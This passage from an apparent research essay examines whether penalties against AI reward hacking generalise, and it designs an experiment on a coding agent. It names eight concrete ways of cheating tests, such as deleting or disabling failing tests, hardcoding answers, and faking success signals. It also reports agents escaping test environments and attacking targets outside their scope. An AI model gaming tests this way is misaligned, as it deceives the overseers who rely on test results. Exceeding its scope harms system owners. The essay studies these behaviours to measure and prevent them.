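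These events show that the behaviour happened, but not whether training ever penalised it or how often the model would have done it without a penalty, so they do not prove that penalties fail. Incident reports also leave out the tasks on which an agent stayed within its limits, so the number of incidents does not show how rare the behaviour is. Suppose a penalty cuts a harmful action from one task in 1,000 to one in 100,000. If companies then give their agents 200 times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles, even though the penalty made the action a hundred times rarer.

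A penalty may also have worked only in cases like those used in training. If developers penalised agents for leaving a test environment in simple exercises, and the incident involved many agents working for days, then the training didn't cover the situation in which the agents failed, as with Claude 4 and tools. Rewards that conflicted with the penalty could also have led to the failure. METR concluded that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked, which is what one would expect if earlier training had rewarded high scores regardless of how agents got them. It would also fit agents that thought the scorer was a legitimate part of the puzzle. To choose among these explanations, investigators need the training record and a comparison with a model that never received the penalty.

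The written reasoning is more informative than the event alone. An agent that notes that an attack is out of scope and then continues has some representation of the limit, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain its behaviour. The Claude case is harder to interpret. If the model really believed the targets were simulations, it was wrong about the facts, and it might have followed a rule against attacking real systems had it known the targets were real. If it adopted that belief because it permitted the attack, its reasoning resembles that of Khursheed and colleagues' models, which decided that a weapon was too small to count.

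## How to test whether a learned constraint reaches behaviour

Unlike incident reports, an experiment can include an agent that never received the penalty. The following design for the invented coding agent combines methods that researchers have used separately.

### Eight kinds of cheating

The agent again receives faulty programs with tests, and it has eight ways to pass the tests without repairing the program. In four of them, it tampers with the failing test by deleting it, switching it off, changing its expected answer, or widening its allowed margin of error. In the other four, it leaves the tests alone and instead writes the expected answers into the program, makes the program behave differently during a test run, redefines equality so that every answer counts as a match, or ends the run early with a signal that reports success.

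The grader penalises two kinds from each group, and the researchers hold out the other four. They then swap the two sets and repeat the experiment, since a held-out kind might persist only because it is the easiest. In a harder version, the grader penalises all four kinds of tampering, and the researchers look for a change in the kinds that do not alter the tests.

During training, the held-out kinds should earn neither reward nor penalty, so the training program discards every attempt that contains one instead of letting it collect the reward for passing. (A developer whose grader misses four kinds can't do this. A further version could leave the reward in place and measure how far the agent switches to the kinds that still pay.)

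Each test task makes one kind of cheating easy, and the violation rate is the share of attempts in which the agent tries it. To find violations, the researchers run hidden tests on the finished programs, log every change to a file, and read a sample of attempts.

### What to compare the penalty with

A fall in cheating after the penalty could have several causes, so the experiment needs four groups of agents that start from the same weights. The first receives the penalty. The second learns from good demonstrations, which include honest repairs and honest reports that the agent found no repair. The third gets a written rule in its prompt and no training. Each time the grader penalises an attempt in the first group, the program penalises a randomly chosen attempt in the fourth.

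Random penalties apply to honest and dishonest attempts alike, so on average they make neither less likely. They still add the same extra training and noise as targeted penalties. If the group penalized for cheating cheats less than the group penalized at random, the likely reason is that its penalties targeted cheating.

The written rule shows whether the agent can already recognise the held-out kinds as cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) offers suitable wordings. It compared prompts ranging from a request to cheat at every opportunity, through a neutral version, to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat so blatantly. One plain version told agents, "do not resort to reward hacks". If such a rule nearly eliminates the held-out kinds and the penalty does not, the agent could tell that they were cheating, but training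 with the penalty did not make it act on that knowledge. The permissive wordings, such as one telling agents that their only goal was to pass the grading script, can be used to add pressure to cheat.

### Where to measure

The researchers then test all four groups in several settings:

| Test | Criterion | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The training tasks again | None, but it shows whether the penalty worked at all | The agent may have memorised the tasks |
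| The same tasks in new wording | New cases, in a weak form | The agent may recognise the task behind the wording |
| Held-out kinds of cheating | New kinds of case | Some kinds may be harder to carry out |
| Tasks without signs of grading | New cases | The agent may still suspect a test |
| Tasks with no honest solution | Pressure | The agent may take the task for a puzzle about the tests |
| All of these after unrelated training | Further training | The training may be too brief to disturb anything |
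| A review of someone else's code | Other reasoning | The agent may object to every missing test, even an obsolete one |

Khursheed and colleagues used ImpossibleBench, which changes the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. The tasks then have no honest solution, so any pass is a violation and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions.

To test the effect of visible grading, researchers can prepare two versions of each task, one that mentions a grader and a score and one that doesn't. A higher violation rate in the second version is strong evidence that the model learned "do not delete tests where a grader looks". Equal rates are weaker evidence against this, since models often detect unannounced evaluations.

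Violation rates also need a measure of task success beside them, because an agent that attempts nothing never cheats. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports the cheating rate and the share of problems solved on the first attempt, and adds two coding benchmarks outside the training distribution. For the coding agent, success has to mean passing the hidden tests, because it can pass the visible ones by cheating. The researchers should also ask the agent to remove some obsolete tests and count how often it refuses.

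Task difficulty can also look like restraint. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests and found lower rates on hard LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, an easier benchmark. The paper attributes this to cheating being harder to carry out on harder problems. Counting only successful cheats would miss failed attempts, so the violation rate here includes every attempt.

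### An invented result

Suppose the experiment gives the following percentages. All of them are invented, and "penalised kinds" means the same four kinds for every group.

| Agents | Penalised kinds | Held-out kinds | Honest repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Penalty | 1% | 14% | 52% |
| Good demonstrations | 6% | 8% | 54% |
| Written rule | 5% | 6% | 49% |
| Random penalties | 30% | 22% | 45% |

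The penalty worked very well on the kinds it covered. To see how far it spread, divide the fall in the held-out kinds by the fall in the penalised ones:

$$\text{propagation} = \frac{20-14}{20-1} = \frac{6}{19} \approx 0.32$$

A value of 0 would mean that the correction affected only the penalised kinds, and a value of 1 would mean that it extended fully to the others. A negative value would mean that the agent had switched from the penalised kinds to the others.

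Cheating rose in the group with random penalties because it still earned the reward for passing. That group shows where the agents would have ended up without a targeted penalty, so it is arguably the fairer baseline. With that baseline, propagation is (22 − 14)/(30 − 1), or about 0.28.

The ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or from the model's scores, which training changes to shift the probabilities. In the notation used earlier for a choice between two actions, the fall from 20% to 1% changes the score *z* by 3.2, while the fall from 20% to 14% changes it by only 0.43. Propagation measured in scores is therefore 0.13. Both ratios are correct, but the one based on probabilities describes how many violations disappear, while the one based on scores comes closer to how much of the change in the model carried over.

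The ratio should be quoted with the rates, because a treatment that lowered both sets from 20% to 19% would have a propagation of 1 and be nearly useless. In the table, good demonstrations have a ratio of 12/14, or 0.86, but leave the agent cheating six times as often as the penalty does on the penalised kinds. A developer might well want both treatments. The written rule lowers cheating on the held-out kinds to 6%, so these agents could recognise most of that cheating, and the 14% that remains after the penalty isn't mainly due to ignorance.

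### How many attempts, and how many models

A test with no violations does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, then *n* independent attempts all come out clean with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

3,000 attempts with no detected violations put the violation rate below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 violations in a million tasks. If the detectors miss half of all violations, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%.

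Comparing two groups takes a different calculation. To tell a rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% *power*. Telling 5% from 2.5% takes about 900 attempts per group. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700, although the second rate is again half the first.

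A ratio is less certain than the rates used to calculate it. If each of the four rates is based on 900 attempts, the invented propagation value of 0.32 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.13 to 0.50.

Both formulas assume independent attempts, but 30 attempts at one task are not independent, because whatever leads the agent to break the constraint once will probably do so again. In the extreme case where all attempts at a task turn out alike, 3,000 attempts at 100 tasks give only as much information as 100 independent attempts. If no violations occur, the upper limit on the violation rate is then 3% instead of 0.1%. With *m* attempts per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of attempts grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For example, with ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.2, a test that would need 900 independent attempts needs about 2,500. Writing more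 tasks is therefore usually better than repeating the old ones.

None of these attempts shows what would have happened if training had gone slightly differently. Two runs with the same penalty see different samples and can finish with different habits. Suppose four runs end with held-out rates of 6%, 12%, 16% and 22%. The average is the 14% in the table, but the 95% interval for the method runs from about 3% to 25%, which includes the 20% where the agents began. More attempts would hardly help. With *R* runs and *n* attempts per run, the variance of the average is

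$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rn}$$

where σ is the spread between runs. With 900 attempts each, the first term contributes a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points and the second only 0.6. Researchers can reduce the first term only by training more models. Khursheed and colleagues did so in their experiments on cheating, and plotted each repeated training as its own dot beside the average.

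### Failures too rare for the test set

Suppose one task in 10,000 leaves a copy of the answers on the disk, and the agent always uses it. A set of 3,000 test tasks has a 74% chance of containing no such task. A million tasks in deployment would contain about 100 of them.

One response is to measure how close the agent comes to cheating on tasks where it behaves well. If the model gives the deletion command a probability of 6% but the agent does something else, that is a near miss. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed extrapolating from the worst near misses. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Suppose one task in 10 has a probability of cheating above 0.06%, one in 100 above 1.1%, and one in 1,000 above 6.6%. On these scales, the three points lie on a line that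 reaches 55% at one task in a million.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026; earlier titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*) shows when such a forecast goes wrong. The line describes the kinds of task in the test set, so the forecast tends to be too low if deployment contains a rare, riskier kind that the test set lacks. In a test on real user prompts marked as toxic, the risk was the probability that a model would open its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models.

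One proposal is to change the model so that its worst failures lie on the line used to forecast them. Training repeatedly splits the tasks at random into a small set that stands for the evaluation and a large one that stands for deployment, and uses the forecast's error as the loss. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model only to leak less.

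A more predictable model is not necessarily safer. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked the gradients that would raise a risk score. They also warn that a model can lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password in a later part of its reply, which the score does not cover. When they sampled whole replies from larger models, the original leaked in 388 of 8,064 replies and the trained one in none. The models had at most 8 billion weights. The method also needs samples of the rare behaviour during training, so it can't prepare an agent for a kind of cheating nobody has thought of.

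### Whether a corrected fact reaches other answers

Tests of knowledge need a different method, because a model that answers correctly may have known the answer before training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Believe It or Not* by teaching models false claims. If a model then reasons from one of those claims, the training must be responsible.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some contradicted basic knowledge, such as a law on which gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Others were subtle technical errors or invented news. The researchers mainly fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each step used the pretraining loss, the same next-word penalty as before, but to instil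 a single belief. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and *mechanistic editing*, which overwrites the weights that link a subject to a fact.

*Belief depth*, as they define it, has three parts. The first is whether a model uses a fact in distant inferences. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write different code for a smart oven and different safety advice for a bakery. It should also give a different estimate of the bakery's maintenance costs, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Fine-tuned and prompted models passed this test for most facts, while mechanistically edited models mostly failed. The test addresses the criterion about other reasoning, but a prompted model can pass without any change to its weights, so a pass may only mean that the model is acting as if the fact were true.

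The second part of the test is whether the model keeps what it learned when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had it argue for four turns with another model that pointed out contradictions. Models given the fact in a prompt often gave it up, while models fine-tuned on it mostly kept it, except when the fact was among the most absurd. Long reasoning made little difference, and models changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. This test can mislead because some models defend any claim, so the same challenges should also target facts that the training never touched.

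The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single score for "belief" would have hidden this difference between the two tasks.

The remaining part to test is internal representation. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted facts. The probes classified most of these facts as true, whether they came from fine-tuning or from a prompt. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts to the test set that they had not implanted, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts before testing it on the last. These probes caught most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones, which were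 the invented events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated just before it.

Slocum and colleagues point out that when a probe detects a false statement, this does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Their synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and a probe could pick up traces of that difference.

The variety of prompts also mattered. When the researchers generated the same number of documents from fewer prompts, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the fact much less in distant inferences. A developer who checked only direct questions would have missed the difference.

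Researchers could test whether the coding agent has learned that deleting a failing test can leave the fault in place. They could ask the agent how many complaints to expect after a release in which someone removed the last failing test, then have a senior colleague insist that the missing test makes no difference. If the penalty taught the agent something about software, its estimate should be higher than that of the agents with random penalties, and should stay higher after the colleague disagrees.

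### Ripple effects

Earlier work on editing facts used a simpler test of the same idea. Slocum and colleagues cite Cohen and colleagues' 2023 study of *ripple effects*, the changes elsewhere in a model's knowledge that should follow from an edit. Suppose a team moves its tests to another folder and trains the agent on the new location. The agent should change the command it uses to run the tests and the instructions it gives a new colleague, but its behaviour on other projects should stay the same. The share of dependent answers that change measures how far the new knowledge propagates, and the share of unrelated answers that stay the same shows whether the correction went too far.

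A ripple effect follows logically from the correction, unlike a held-out kind of cheating. The researchers therefore know the right answer in advance, provided the edit settles the question. An edit saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, doesn't settle whether the year would have a different length or something else would keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs of background for each false fact partly to settle such questions. Without that background, a model can fail a ripple test by choosing a reasonable answer that the researchers did not expect.

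Mechanistic editing often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief, so an edit could pass a ripple test with only a few questions and still fail on others.

### Newer versions of the belief tests

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used similar tests in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* on models that play a historical figure such as Darwin. They inserted a claim the figure would have believed into the model's own reply, then responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. To measure internal change, they scaled a truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1, then recorded how far training moved the false claims on this scale.

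| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim | Shift on the truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of answers in character | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

The model in the first row identified itself as the historical figure 98.4% of the time but rarely defended the figure's beliefs. Character training included DPO with the model's own out-of-character answers as the rejected ones, so it penalised those answers. It also included written self-descriptions, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. *Emergent misalignment* is a broad turn toward harmful answers after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Its row uses different false claims, including some about atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

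The tests rank the methods differently. Character training produced the firmest defence, but it shifted the probe's readings less than half as much as emergent misalignment did. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track something related to belief, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear, rather than belief itself.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one model to accept whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On facts that the model had never seen in training, this belief rate rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. Adding documents about the same facts raised the rate much less, from 0.21 with one document per fact to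 0.32 with 500 in a smaller experiment with 40 facts.

If penalties behave in a similar way, four penalised kinds of cheating may be too few. The experiment could keep the total number of penalties constant and vary the number of kinds from one to several dozen. If the propagation ratio rose steadily with the number of kinds, that would suggest covering more kinds works better than penalising each one more often.

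Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the prompt, giving a reward of 1 for acting on the fact without naming its source and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose on most of their held-out tests. They point out that the model may have learned only not to mention the tag, since the reward was based on the same behaviour that defines the belief rate. So they added a measure not used in training, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words and counts terms such as "false" and "mistaken". By this measure, the model did not represent the tagged facts as false. But under repeated objections, it abandoned them more often than models fine-tuned on each fact separately. The coding experiment likewise needs at least one detector that the grader never uses.

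### What a probe shows, and what an intervention adds

A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but not that anything later in the network uses it. For example, suppose an agent contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are both +1 when the fault remains and −1 when it is gone. The agent approves a release whenever *a* is negative. A probe that reads *b* is right every time, but changing *b* would not affect any decision because the decisions depend only on *a*.

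To find out which case applies, researchers have to change the activations while the agent works. If *h* is the internal state and *d* is the direction that the probe found, scaled to length 1, they can remove whatever points that way:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\; h\cdot d)\,d$$

*From Rebound to Remedy* used this kind of intervention to counter cheating, applying it in the middle and later layers while the model wrote its solutions. For the coding agent, *d* would be a direction that indicates a remaining fault. Removing it should make the agent more likely to approve a release with a deleted test, and adding it while the agent reviews a sound program should make the agent hesitate. If both happen, the agent's decisions depend on that direction. If the probe stays accurate but neither change affects what the agent does, the information is present but the agent doesn't use it, at least not through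 that direction.

A large enough push in any direction disrupts a network, so researchers need to compare the intervention with pushes of equal size in random directions and check that the agent can still program. One direction can also represent several things at once, such as a remaining fault and the presence of a grader. If an intervention doesn't change behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the fact, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Intervening tests the criterion about other reasoning more directly than any questionnaire, but the result applies only to one direction in one model.

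### New opponents and relearning

All the tests so far use tasks that someone wrote in advance. KataGo withstood the attacks it had trained against but lost to opponents trained afterwards, so the coding agent should face a new opponent too. After training ends, the researchers freeze the agent and train a second model to write tasks that make the agent cheat. The second model earns a reward only when the agent cheats on a task that has an honest solution, because otherwise it could earn the reward by writing impossible tasks.

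An opponent's attacks test the agents under pressure and on new cases at the same time. The useful result is how much computing the opponent needs to reach, say, a 10% violation rate, compared with what it needs against the agents with random penalties. A failed attack may only mean that the opponent was weak. If the opponent can't make even the agents with random penalties cheat, its failure against the others isn't evidence of a constraint. A successful attack can make a constraint look weaker than it is in ordinary use if it depends on gibberish that no user would type.

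The last test measures how fast the cheating comes back. The researchers train the agent to delete tests again and count the steps until it does so in 10% of attempts. Quick relearning suggests that the penalty left the old behaviour largely in place. This test applies the criterion about further training, and it can also reveal a tendency that the violation rate no longer shows.

How resistant an agent looks depends heavily on the method of retraining. Reinforcement learning restores a rare behaviour as slowly as penalties remove it, whatever the reason it is rare. In the earlier two-action example, raising the rate of deletion from 1% back to 10% with rewards takes about 95/η units of training time. Imitating examples of deletion takes only about 2.5/η, because the examples supply the behaviour directly, so the same agent would look almost 40 times as resistant when retrained with rewards.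 Examples are therefore better for finding out what remains in the weights, and rewards are better for estimating what a badly designed training run would do.

Relearning speed also needs a baseline, because deleting a file is easy to learn. The researchers could teach the agent an equally simple habit it never had, such as renaming a file before it finishes. If the agent needs 200 examples to learn the new habit but only 40 to relearn deletion, the difference suggests that a tendency to delete remained. If both take 200, relearning speed gives no evidence of a remaining tendency, though the agent may still be able to delete a test.
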